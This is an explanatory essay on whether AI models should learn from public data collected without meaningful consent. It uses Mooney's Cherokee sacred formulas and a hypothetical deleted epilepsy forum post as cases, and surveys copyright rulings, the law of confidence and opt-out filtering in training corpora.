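# Should AI models learn from public data that was gathered without meaningful consent?

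## What was collected, how it became public and how models learn from it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, most of it from the public web. OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 model that set the pattern for later ones, learned from 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on building training collections from openly licensed material, GPT-3's raw data included 45 terabytes of compressed web pages and some digitised books. The models documented in 2025 learned from 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

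A good part of the web is about people who never chose to be written about, or who spoke to one listener and ended up with an audience of millions. Officials wrote down what colonised people told them, anthropologists bought or copied religious texts, hospitals and prisons kept files on patients and prisoners, and members of online support groups described their illnesses to one another. Much of this material is now free for anyone to copy. People disagree about whether AI developers should train models on it and who has the right to decide.

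### Access and agreement

A text is publicly available when anyone can read or copy it, whether or not the people in it agreed. Meaningful consent is agreement by someone who understood the use, could refuse without penalty, and had the right to make the decision. Coercive collection is gathering under force, threat, or a dependence so strong that refusal was not a real choice. Kerri J. Malloy, who teaches Native American and Indigenous studies at San José State University, argues in *The Protection That Tribal Nations’ Data Needs*, an opinion column in Governing, that an institution's willingness to open its records is no evidence that the tribe consented.

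Short of meaningful consent there are degrees, and later arguments turn on them. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Force: guards, overseers or officials took information from people they held, in camps, in prisons or under slavery.
- Dependence: people answered because the collector, or the power behind the collector, controlled something they needed. Colonial officials, missions and researchers who paid informants in hardship all had this kind of hold.
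- Consent to another purpose: a singer agreed to a linguist's field recording, or a patient wrote to other patients on a support forum, and neither agreed to anything beyond that.
- No question asked: someone's name, body or illness went into a record without anyone approaching them at all.

Collection by force is always coercive, and collection that relies on dependence is coercive when the dependence is deep enough. The other two grades can occur without pressure. A single record can also fall into more than one grade. If a patient posts about her own illness and mentions her sister's, the information about herself falls under consent to another purpose, but nobody asked the sister.

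The material comes in four main kinds. Colonial-era documents include the lists of Native American words that Thomas Jefferson requested from missionaries and from army officers such as Lewis and Clark. *Archival Initiatives for the Indigenous Collections at the American Philosophical Society* (Carpenter, 2019) describes their history. Ethnographic records are what researchers wrote down or recorded while studying a people, such as the Passamaquoddy songs and stories recorded on wax cylinders in 1890. Institutional archives hold files like the case notes that an asylum's staff kept on patients who could not leave. Scraped forums are discussion sites that software has copied wholesale. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of its users' comments; the users themselves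 were not plaintiffs.

### How James Mooney got the Cherokee formulas

James Mooney's collection of Cherokee ritual texts shows most of the difficulties at once. Mooney worked for the Bureau of Ethnology, a US government office that studied Native American peoples. In 1887 and 1888 he gathered about six hundred texts on the Cherokee reservation in North Carolina: prayers, songs and prescriptions for curing the sick, hunting, winning love and destroying enemies. Healers, whom he called shamans, had written them "for their own use" in the Cherokee script that Sequoyah invented in 1821. They kept the texts from laypeople and rival healers, and during a ceremony they spoke the words too quietly for even the patient to make out. The government printed a selection in 1891 as *The Sacred Formulas of the Cherokees*, which begins with Mooney's frank account of how he obtained the texts.

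Mooney's first source was a healer called Swimmer, whom he was paying for stories and old customs. Swimmer mentioned songs that hunters sang to attract bears, but made an excuse when Mooney asked to hear one. The next day Mooney told him that he was being paid to tell all he knew, and that if he kept refusing, someone else would get the work. Swimmer replied that the songs were secret and that hunters paid as much as five dollars for one. Mooney then said that he only wanted to preserve the songs, so that the world would know how much the Cherokees had known, and that medicine men of other tribes had already sent theirs to Washington. This touched Swimmer's pride, and he agreed on condition that nobody but the interpreter would listen and that nobody would discuss these matters in front of other Indians. Other healers tried to stop him, arguing that the knowledge would be locked up in Washington,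 out of Cherokee reach, and Mooney admits that he had no answer to this. Swimmer eventually produced a notebook of about 240 pages, half of them full. Mooney gave him a blank book to copy the formulas into and bought the original.

Wilnoti, the son of a dead healer, took longer to persuade. He refused to sell his father's papers because he wanted to learn from them. When Mooney told him that the younger generation would soon have no use for such knowledge, he refused again, saying that the papers might reach Swimmer. The following summer he agreed to lend but not sell them, provided that only the chief and the interpreter saw them. Mooney kept pressing him for several weeks and got the papers outright, with permission to show them to anyone he chose for copying or explanation. Mooney writes that Wilnoti's main objection was to parting with his father's handwriting, not to the money offered.

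A widow named Ayâsta and her three sons sold her husband's book for half a dollar and another book to write in. She had already torn out and destroyed the formulas for making a husband and wife hate each other, so that her sons would never learn them. Mooney still printed a formula with a similar purpose, from Swimmer, under the heading "To separate lovers". The daughter of another healer, Black Fox, let Mooney go through her father's papers on condition that he keep the matter secret from outsiders. None of the sample formulas in Mooney's table of contents bears her father's name, but he published the story of the visit, including her condition.

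Nobody used force. Mooney paid, gave reasons, and accepted a refusal for as long as a winter. Dependence played a large part, most clearly in the threat to Swimmer's pay, though Mooney does not record how badly Swimmer needed the money. The book also gives only Mooney's side, and he had every reason to make himself look persuasive. It is hard to say exactly what the sellers agreed to. Swimmer did want strangers to judge how much he knew, and his conditions, like Wilnoti's, were aimed at neighbours and rivals more than at Washington. Publication in a government series strained those conditions. A free web page that any Cherokee with a phone can open breaks them completely, and nobody in 1887 could have asked about that.

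The wider setting also makes it harder to see these as ordinary sales. *Sources for the history of ethnosciences*, which examines how Western scholars approached Cherokee medicine, places the Bureau among the American institutions "weaponized for internal colonialism". The Smithsonian's National Anthropological Archives, which now holds the Bureau's records, acknowledges in its own guidance that researchers gathered some of its collections "in an extractive or abusive manner", according to *Access Policies for Native American Archival Materials in the National Anthropological Archives* (Marsh, Leopold and colleagues, 2020). The rival healers had a point, since by Mooney's reckoning the Bureau ended up with the great majority of the manuscripts of this kind that the Cherokees had possessed, and their owners had copied only a little of the material.

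### From the printed page to the crawler

Publication in 1891 put the formulas into libraries. The government later printed a further volume of Cherokee formulas and prescriptions, *The Swimmer manuscript* (Mooney and Olbrechts, 1932). Copyright gives authors and publishers control over copying for a limited term, after which the work enters the public domain and anyone may reproduce it. A catalogue record for the online edition of Mooney lists it as public domain in the United States. Copyright law had no equivalent of the healers' rules about who might hear a formula, so those rules did not expire with the copyright. *AI Reflections*, by staff at the University of British Columbia's Indigenous Initiatives, says that knowledge a people owns and looks after collectively fits badly into copyright. It also describes how researchers, governments and churches collected a great deal of Indigenous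 material without consent. Publishers printed this material, others digitised it, and bots can now scrape it.

Mooney's book has been digitised at least twice. The website sacred-texts.com scanned it in February 2001, with a notice allowing non-commercial use as long as the notice stayed attached. A copy of that text is now on an unrelated site. In 2008 Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free electronic books, released its own edition, made from page images that the Bibliothèque nationale de France had put online. Its header permits use of the file with "almost no restrictions whatsoever".

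A crawler is a program that visits web addresses one after another and saves what it finds. Much of the text used to train language models passed through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes that its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, never logs in, and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what automated visitors should leave alone. Other crawlers go directly to institutions that hold old documents. For *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg (2025) surveyed dozens of galleries, libraries, archives and museums after reports that bots, apparently building AI datasets, were overloading their online collections.

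Some archives restrict the copying of Cherokee formulas, but they hold them in collections that web crawlers don't reach. The American Philosophical Society, a learned society in Philadelphia, holds formulas and curing charms that Will West Long helped to collect. Long had copied formulas for Mooney when he was about nineteen. The society's catalogue page, *Frank Gouldsmith Speck Cherokee Collection*, states that nobody may reproduce many of the items or photograph them in the reading room. The society's protocols (American Philosophical Society, 2014) give Cherokee sacred formulas as an example of culturally sensitive material and forbid copying such material without the express permission of the community it came from. The stated aim is to keep it off the internet. The Newberry Library's *Access to Culturally Sensitive Indigenous Materials* uses the same definition, including the example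 of Cherokee formulas.

Carpenter, the Society's curator of Native American materials, explains that staff mark a restriction by writing it into the catalogue description, labelling the folder, and listing the folder on the spine of its box. Staff could not tell from the pages alone what to restrict, because the manuscripts were in Cherokee, with sparse English notes by white anthropologists. The library also lacked the authority to judge them. In October 2013 elders of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians travelled to Philadelphia and sorted the private texts from the harmless ones, releasing some that the library had been restricting for no reason.

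None of this reaches the web copies of Mooney's 1891 book, which carry only a notice that anyone may use the text. A crawler requests an address, receives a file and stores it, and the only restrictions it checks for are those in robots.txt. Only a site's operator can write that file, so a Cherokee elder who objects to material on Project Gutenberg cannot add an objection to it. The Smithsonian requires its repositories to take down online content when Native communities ask, as Marsh and colleagues describe, but that rule covers only the Smithsonian's own websites.

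Developers then filter crawled pages to build a training corpus, the collection of text, sound or images from which a model learns. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions filters against hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information, and it tells website owners they can use robots.txt to block the company's crawler. It does not describe any filter based on how people came to appear in a text. The corpus for one of OpenAI's newest models includes text from Common Crawl, according to the *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which European law requires the company to publish.

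It is reasonable to guess that Mooney's book is in there, but it is only a guess. The AI Accountability Lab evaluated 38 such summaries in August 2026 and found that most providers cite Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they used. None of the providers named the websites they had crawled themselves.

### What training does to a text

A neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with 2x + 5, where the adjustable numbers are 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 makes the same input give a different output. A modern network has billions of these numbers, called weights. They start out random, so the network's output is gibberish at first.

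Training changes the network's weights a little at a time. For example, Mooney's account of how disease began includes the sentence "The bears were the first to meet in council in their townhouse". The software gives the network everything up to the last word, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software compares these probabilities with the word that follows, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made "townhouse" more likely. It repeats this across the whole corpus. In this way, the network learns grammar, facts and style, and roughly what Cherokee myths contain.

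Mooney's book runs to 98 pages, perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, which is about seven billionths of a 14-trillion-token corpus. No particular part of the weights corresponds to the book, so nobody can remove it from the model the way they would delete a file. Small shares can still leave traces, and experiments have tried to measure when models memorise passages of their corpus, meaning that they can reproduce them nearly word for word.

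Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A developer might use it to make a model answer questions politely, or to improve its Cherokee with a few thousand good sentences. It changes the model's weights, as the first round of training does, but a person has usually picked the examples and so had a chance to find out where they came from.

Retrieval, unlike training, does not change a model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents, or the live web, and gives the model relevant passages to use for that answer. If the archive or website that holds a document withdraws it, the next search will not find it. An archive could in principle make its Cherokee manuscripts available for retrieval on terms that the Eastern Band sets, and end the arrangement on a day's notice. But withdrawing the archive's copy would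 not remove what a model had already learned from the 1891 book in training.

### A post that its author deletes

The people in the Cherokee case are long dead, but the author in this second, invented example is alive and can object. Suppose that in 2021 a woman with epilepsy joins a public support forum under a nickname. She writes that she stopped taking her medication while pregnant, had a seizure at work and hid the cause from her employer. She gives her age, town and job because another member in a similar position has asked for details, and she adds that her sister also has epilepsy. Anyone can read the forum without an account, because the people who run it want worried strangers to find it through a search engine.

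Three weeks later a crawler copies the page. In 2023 a colleague recognises her from the post, so she deletes it from the forum, and as far as she can see it is gone. In 2026 a company building a training corpus downloads archived crawls from several years, including the one from 2021, and her post becomes part of the corpus.

No one in this story breaks a rule. The crawler obeyed the forum's robots.txt file, which did not bar it, and she could not have barred it herself. Deleting a post from the forum does not notify anyone who already holds a copy. If she had found out about the archive and asked it to remove her post, she would have got only part of what she wanted. Skrenta says Common Crawl responds to removal requests by leaving the address out of later crawls and hiding it in its search tools, because it cannot edit archive files it has already published. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends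 archive practices amid deletion claims* repeats what he told a reporter about the archive: "You can't delete anything from it". The company could still have left the post out of its corpus if it had known to look for it. After training, honoring the same request would mean changing a model.

The post is an easier case than the formulas in that its author and her current wishes are known. It is also harder, because no archive has labelled it, no nation represents her, and the same files contain millions of similar posts.

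### Four positions

There are broadly four positions on using such data. The first is that developers may train on anything publicly available and should address any harm in the model's outputs. The second is exclusion, which means keeping material gathered without meaningful consent out of the training corpus and removing its effect from models that have already learned from it. The third is contextual framing, familiar to many archivists, which means including the material with an account of who collected it, from whom and how. The fourth is community-controlled access, under which the source community (the people from whom a record was taken and their descendants) decides who may use it and for what.

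## The case for learning from whatever is public

People argued that published knowledge belongs to everyone long before language models existed, and many who make the argument today have no stake in an AI company. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the organisations that filed briefs defending AI training in the case include the American Library Association, the American Council of the Blind and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Their briefs concern newspaper articles, whose publishers can speak for themselves. A general case for openness must also cover Swimmer's bear songs, and its defenders think it does.

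### Why keep public material open

One old argument is that sharing knowledge takes nothing from anyone. Thomas Jefferson compared ideas to fire, which can spread without weakening at its source. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a 1918 dissent that knowledge, once communicated, is "free as the air to common use". Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, said in 1990 that passing on useful information "makes humanity wealthier no matter who is distributing". The anthropologist Kimberly Christen quotes all three in *Does Information Really Want to be Free?* (2012) as sources of a tradition she then criticises.

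On this view, a developer who copies Mooney's 1891 book does not deprive anyone else of it. Copying may even repair some of the damage. The healers who tried to stop Mooney feared that their knowledge would be locked away in Washington, but a free web edition lets any Cherokee read part of what the government bought.

Defenders also argue that copyright is meant to be temporary. The US Constitution allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights only "for limited Times", and every book published in the United States before 1931 is now free for any use. Requiring permission for AI training, they say, would restore exclusive control over such works. Someone would have to hold the right to refuse, and that might be a museum that wants fees or a government that wants people to forget old abuses.

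Mooney pressed Wilnoti for weeks to hand over his father's papers, but a programmer born a century later is not to blame for that. Leaving the papers out of a model's training data also would not return them to anyone.

The strongest moral argument is that excluding data gathered without meaningful consent silences colonised people a second time. Officials, missionaries and anthropologists wrote down or bought much of what survives in writing from colonised peoples of the nineteenth century, often by pressuring the people who supplied it. Colonisers wrote their own letters, laws and memoirs freely, so a filter that removes coerced material to protect colonised people would keep the colonisers' account of events and drop most of the other side. A model trained that way would answer questions about Cherokee medicine from settlers' newspapers, without the texts that healers wrote in the Cherokee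 script. It would take experiments to measure how much models lose when developers leave such texts out, but the worry doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

A consent test applied equally to everyone would also remove most of the historical record. Nobody asked for the consent of the defendants in old court files, the households in a census, the dead in a parish register or the people whom reporters and biographers wrote about. Limiting the test to data gathered through force or deep dependence would remove fewer records, but they would be the worst ones to lose, because plantation inventories, camp registers and asylum case notes are the evidence of what the people in charge did.

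The last argument is practical, since nobody can trace and ask everyone who appears in trillions of words. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) tells the New York court that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, and that judges should look at what a model outputs under realistic conditions. His subject is copyright, but the same approach also suits the wider position that models should be allowed to learn from public data and harm should be dealt with at the point where someone could suffer it.

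### What the law permits

US law allows people to copy protected works without permission when the copying counts as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The main dispute in the AI cases is whether training is transformative, meaning it puts the work to a new purpose.

Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether AI training is fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training transformative. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had failed to show harm to their market, and he wrote that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general.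 EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes both decisions as tied to the facts before each judge. A court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the Bartz case in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

The first appeals ruling went against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld Thomson Reuters's win over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used headnotes to help train a legal search engine. Headnotes are short summaries that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, attach to court opinions. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) explains the reasoning. Both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find law, so the judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross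 could have written its training questions from millions of free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The ruling's reach is uncertain because Ross's engine returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing itself. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court emphasized this point.

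The New York case could settle more, since it concerns ChatGPT. When Rijo wrote on 2 November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on fair use. The Trump administration has filed a brief supporting OpenAI. *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes the brief as advisory and apparently the government's first in these disputes. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rights holders, argues that a working market for training licences already exists and that Bartz and Kadrey are poor guides. The Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. An archive that wants to be able to withdraw a document would prefer retrieval to training, because retrieval is the only one of the two it can end.

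Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions, and rights holders cannot opt out of this exception. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American brief with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, under which a company offering a general-purpose model in Europe should honour the reservations wherever it trained the model.

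These disputes don't matter for works whose copyright has expired. Neither fair use nor the opt-out applies to Mooney's book, for example, because nobody owns the copyright.

### Whom copyright protects

The law supports training on old records about as strongly as it could, but it deals with authors and publishers, and the people who appear in those records are seldom either.

Copyright normally goes to whoever writes the words down or makes the recording, or to their employer or publisher. The linguist who records a singer has rights in the tape. The asylum, not the patient, has rights in its case notes. The Bartz settlement pays the owners of copyright in registered books, so a person whose life is described in one of those books gets no share. Christen describes the same gap between countries. Lawmakers classed the collective works of Indigenous peoples as "folklore" and left them outside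 copyright, so wealthy countries could charge for their own books and music while anyone could exploit everyone else's songs and designs for free.

The woman with epilepsy is better placed than Swimmer because she wrote her post and has owned the copyright in it since she typed it. In practice, the copyright does little for her. To sue in an American court, she would first have to register the post and then overcome a fair use defence, in which the judge would consider harm to the market for something she never meant to sell. In Europe she has the right to opt out, but the usual way to do so is through a machine-readable notice on the site, which the forum's operator controls. Her sister, whose illness the post also reveals, has no copyright in it.

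A developer who cites fair use therefore addresses the New York Times's complaint, but not the complaint of Swimmer and the sister that someone made public what they had kept private.

### Openness as one culture's rule

Christen's main objection is that supporters of open access treat one culture's norm as the natural state of information. People who quote Brandeis's sentence tend to pass over its condition that knowledge becomes free as the air "after voluntary communication to others". Christen argues that museums and archives hold a vast store of material that nobody gave voluntarily and that would not generally meet the standard of prior informed consent. Swimmer's sale, made under a threat to his pay, was hardly voluntary in that sense.

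Drawing on the writer Lewis Hyde, Christen also notes that historical commons, the shared lands that give the idea its name, lasted for centuries because strict limits governed who could use them and how much. That makes them a better model for community-controlled access than for an archive of the whole web. Stallman wanted all "generally useful" information to be free, but he did not say who decides what is useful, or allow that some knowledge might do damage in the wrong hands. In many Indigenous communities, people pass on knowledge through obligations to particular relatives or to those who have earned it. *Tensions Related to Openness in Researching Indigenous Peoples' Knowledge Systems*, by Traynor, Foster and Schonwetter, likewise begins its account of research in South Africa with colonial ideas of "science" and "openness".

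Defenders of openness reply that a norm can come from one culture and still be right for others, and that rules about who may know things can protect the powerful inside a community. Christen quotes a version of this complaint. She had helped build an archive with Warumungu people in central Australia that showed each viewer only what that person's sex, family and standing allowed. In a 2008 discussion of the archive on the technology forum Slashdot, one user asked whether Aboriginal people were "not to be allowed to dissent". Christen answers that the community's rules are open to negotiation and change, and that people on social networks choose who sees their posts without anyone calling it oppression. Her answer is convincing about an archive that a community runs for itself, but she doesn't settle the harder question of whether elders may speak for a dissenting granddaughter.

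The other reply is that Mooney's 1891 book is already public. Christen proposes a mild remedy for works in the public domain, which is to add labels telling readers how the community wants them treated. She has shown that open access is a choice that needs defending, but not that reading Mooney today wrongs the Cherokees.

### Theft when nothing goes missing

The claim that sharing deprives nobody holds for a theorem or a cure, but not for anything whose value depends on few people knowing it. Hunters were unlikely to keep paying for Swimmer's bear songs once anyone could read them in a government report, so publication threatened his income even though he kept his own copy.

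Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, argues that taking can be theft even when the owner keeps the original. Goetze starts from artists' protests against image generators and concedes that calling scraping a "heist" is literally false. But on this account, theft is wrong because it uses something that belongs to another person without consent. The idea of ownership comes from John Locke, who held that people own their labour and therefore what they make with it. On this view, a developer who trains on scraped pictures is like a thief who bakes a cake from a farmer's grain, doing real work with something they had no right to use.

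Artists constantly learn from each other without asking, so it looks as if either all art is theft or none is. Goetze answers by looking at what people expect when they share. Artists post pictures knowing that other artists will study them. There was no such understanding about companies copying billions of pictures to build a product that competes with the people who made them, so the companies needed to ask. Goetze compares this with people who post personal details to keep in touch with friends and then find that the platform uses them to sell advertising. (Whether a model learns in the way a human reader does is a separate dispute.)

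The argument suits the epilepsy post. Its author wrote for other patients, and in 2021 few people on a support forum would have expected their posts to help train a commercial model. The argument gets weaker as expectations change. Someone who posts in 2026 has probably heard that companies scrape forums, and a defender of open training could say that she accepted the risk. People can know about a practice without agreeing to it, but Goetze's case relies on most artists having been unaware.

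The argument from labour gives Swimmer a much weaker claim. Goetze holds that no one person can own stories and culture, and that anyone may freely transform works in the public domain. Cherokee healers passed the formulas to one another before Mooney printed them, so the formulas are free to use on both grounds. Goetze also compares scraping to colonial conquest, in which a powerful party seizes a resource, declares a right to it and keeps the profit. That describes Mooney's Bureau well, but it is an argument about power, and Locke's theory of labour doesn't strengthen it.

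James McIntyre argues that a website's owner may bar AI crawlers, just as a gallery may ban cameras, and that creators can bargain with the owner for this protection. Bozenhard (2026) discusses this proposal in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* and objects that most creators have no bargaining power. The owner may also be training its own models on their work, as Meta does with public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. The operator of a small support forum is less likely to train a model, but members still depend on the operator for protection.

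### What this view does with the formulas and the post

Supporters of open training think developers should use Mooney's formulas. They argue that nobody holds a copyright, that the collector did the wrong, that the formulas have been public since 1891, and that the healers' own words are better than a settler's description of them. On this view, a developer worried about harm would restrict the model's answers rather than its training data, perhaps by letting it discuss Cherokee medicine but not recite a formula on request. But the developer would have to know which passages are private, and the library in Philadelphia needed Cherokee elders to identify them. Filtering answers properly therefore takes the same consultation that supporters of open training say nobody can carry out at scale.

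They would use the epilepsy post too, but most of their arguments do not apply to it. Leaving it out would not silence the author, who deleted it herself. Historians would not miss it, at least not soon, and her copyright lasts for seventy years after her death. She also loses something when it is shared, because she had a reason to hide the cause of her seizure from her employer. They can still make the practical argument that the post was public when the crawler collected it and that nobody can ask millions of posters for permission. The proposed safeguard, a filter that blocks answers about named private individuals, would miss her because she wrote under a nickname, though a colleague still recognised her.

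## The case for leaving the material out

Supporters of exclusion agree with supporters of open training that nobody can ask millions of people for permission, but conclude that developers therefore do not have permission. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to borrow a neighbour's car and finds him away has to do without it.

A careful version of the consent principle applies only where people refused, set conditions or had no real chance to refuse. Requiring consent in every case would forbid too much, because people read novels by dead authors without asking permission. Swimmer set conditions on who could hear his songs, so a developer doesn't have to guess what he would have minded. He can't relax those conditions now, but the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians might do so on his behalf. Supporters of exclusion would leave his formulas out until somebody with the standing to agree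 does so.

### Knowledge told in confidence

If a listener accepts information on the understanding that it will go no further, the law of confidence protects the person who shared it, even though copyright protects whoever wrote it down. In 1976 an Australian judge used the law of confidence to block a book.

Charles Mountford was a public servant who took up ethnography without formal training. *Copyright and other protections* (McIntyre and O'Dell, 2005) reports that on a 1940 trip to remote parts of the Northern Territory, Pitjantjatjara elders showed him, in confidence, sites and objects of deep religious importance. About 35 years later he published what he had learned, with photographs and drawings, in the 628-page *Nomads of the Australian desert* (Mountford, 1976). He knew the risk, because he printed a warning that, where traditional religion was still significant, people should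 use the book only after consulting local male religious leaders.

In Foster v Mountford, the Pitjantjatjara Council argued before the Northern Territory's Supreme Court that Mountford's book could seriously disrupt Pitjantjatjara society if women, children and uninitiated men learned what was in it. Under Aboriginal customary laws, revealing certain sacred matters to unqualified people is a serious offence (Australian Law Reform Commission, *Arguments against the Recognition of Aboriginal Customary Laws*). Justice James Muirhead heard only the Council's side and banned the book's sale and display to protect what the men had told Mountford in confidence, though few of them were still alive. In *Foster v Mountford*, Antons (2009) calls the case a landmark, the first Australian decision to take account of Aboriginal customary rights to secrecy.

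The order only partly worked. It applied only in the Northern Territory, although Pitjantjatjara land also extends into two states. Bob Gosford, writing for the Australian news site Crikey, reports that the publisher withdrew the book after selling about 2,000 copies, that a warehouse fire destroyed several hundred more, and that the Aboriginal Arts Board bought the rest. He found the book in the catalogues of at least 70 Australian libraries and on sale in an Adelaide shop for $500.

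The Council did better in 1982, when a Melbourne auctioneer planned to sell more than a thousand of Mountford's lantern slides, over a hundred of which showed secret ceremonies. Howie (1982) recounts in *Pitjantjatjara Council Inc and Peter Nganingu v John Lowe and Lyn Bender* that the Supreme Court of Victoria had the owner hand over the relevant slides, let the Council's representatives pick out the secret ones, and declared that those now belonged to the Council.

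Later rulings show how far this protection goes. In 1998 the Federal Court of Australia heard a case about a textile company that had copied the artist John Bulun Bulun's painting of a sacred waterhole onto fabric. Justice von Doussa refused to make Bulun Bulun's people co-owners of the copyright, which the statute gives to authors. But he held that the artist owed them a duty to protect the picture from misuse, and that their interest in guarding ritual knowledge was "deserving of the protection of the Australian legal system". In the same court's *Wyman on behalf of the Bidjara People v State of Queensland* (2012), Justice Reeves restated the principle from Muirhead's decision, which protects only what people told on condition of secrecy. The Bidjara claimants had offered no evidence of such a condition, so the principle did not help them.

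A developer never spoke to the elders, and might say that any duty of confidence was Mountford's. A 2026 New South Wales decision bears on that reply. *AB v Australian Broadcasting Corporation*, by Austin and Moore, describes how a former partner copied private messages from a group chat of athletes and passed them to a journalist. According to *It's Not Defamation*, by O'Brien Criminal & Civil Solicitors, the judge held that people who receive information they know, or ought to know, came from a breach of confidence can also come under a duty to keep it confidential. The ruling was interim and did not concern sacred knowledge, but a developer who reads Mooney's introduction would know how he got the formulas.

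None of this gives the Cherokees grounds for a lawsuit in 2026. Australian decisions do not bind American courts, and an injunction would do little to protect secret material that libraries have been lending since 1891. Supporters of exclusion can still use the reasoning, which depends on the conditions the listener agreed to rather than on who owns the copyright. Mooney agreed to such conditions with Swimmer and with Black Fox's daughter.

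### What cannot be handed back

The Council could recover the slides because each one was a physical object that somebody had. A developer that trained a model on Mooney's book has nothing comparable to return, because no separate part of the weights contains the book. If the developer also publishes the weights, thousands of people may hold copies that nobody can recall.

Leaving the book out, by contrast, is easy to reverse. Companies train new models regularly, and a company that omits the formulas this year can add them next year if the Eastern Band agrees. Exclusion is therefore the cautious choice while people still disagree about who should decide. Existing models have probably already learned from Mooney, but the argument still applies because developers choose the training data again for each new model.

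A community whose last fluent speakers are in their eighties may want a translation tool now, and it would be harmed if developers excluded all old recordings until somebody settled the ethics. So the argument supports leaving material out while asking for permission, but it is a much weaker reason for never asking.

Supporters of exclusion also worry that using this material encourages others to collect without consent. If companies may train on anything that reaches the web, people who take material without asking supply the training data, while an archive that consults source communities and restricts its files supplies nothing. The Philadelphia library that invited Cherokee elders to sort its manuscripts has no influence on what models learn about Cherokee medicine, while websites that copied Mooney without asking anyone probably have a good deal. This concern is about future collecting,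 so it does not depend on whether someone who learns from wrongfully obtained information shares in the original wrong. It applies most strongly to people who are collecting now, such as forum scrapers, because no policy can affect what Mooney, who died in 1921, collected.

Some institutions and websites that hold such material have already refused to let AI models train on it. The Endangered Languages Project runs a website where people share recordings, lessons and documents in Indigenous and minority languages. False reports, apparently written by AI, had claimed that it was building language models from these contributions. Its *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools* calls training models on them "profoundly unethical, and a gross violation of our values and relationships", and forbids it.

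The project says it refuses because contributors trusted it with their materials and because communities have the right to decide whether, when and how to engage with language technology. It does not condemn the technology. It recommends groups that build language tools on Indigenous terms, such as Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, and says its own use of AI may change as more ethical tools appear. In this case, leaving the material out lets communities make that decision later. But the refusal is written in ordinary English, so crawlers won't follow it unless developers program them to.

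### How a developer keeps something out

Suppose a developer decides to exclude Mooney's Cherokee formulas. Its staff would first list the sources in the planned corpus and look for the book. They would find both digitised editions and at least one stray copy. They would also have to know that the book is contested, which they could not learn from its file name or copyright status. Custodians and source communities could supply lists of contested works. Without those lists, the developer would exclude only the works its staff already knew were contested.

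The next step is filtering by site. To remove one book, staff would block its particular address rather than all of Project Gutenberg. Site-wide blocks make sense where the site's operator wants one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough published example, describes a pair of language models that the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich built with the Swiss national supercomputing centre, using 15 trillion tokens of openly available data in over 1,800 languages.

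Most developers who respect robots.txt follow the version in force when a page was crawled, so a site that barred AI crawlers in 2024 stays in the archived crawls from 2019. The Apertus team took the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text and fetched each one's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If the file barred AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones.

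The Apertus developers describe following robots.txt as respecting the consent of data owners, but this treats whoever runs a website as the owner. A site with no robots.txt available counted as usable, so a forum that had shut down was treated as consenting. The released weights also reflect opt-outs as of a single date, so an operator who barred AI crawlers in 2026 can affect the next Apertus model, but not the copies of this one that people have already downloaded.

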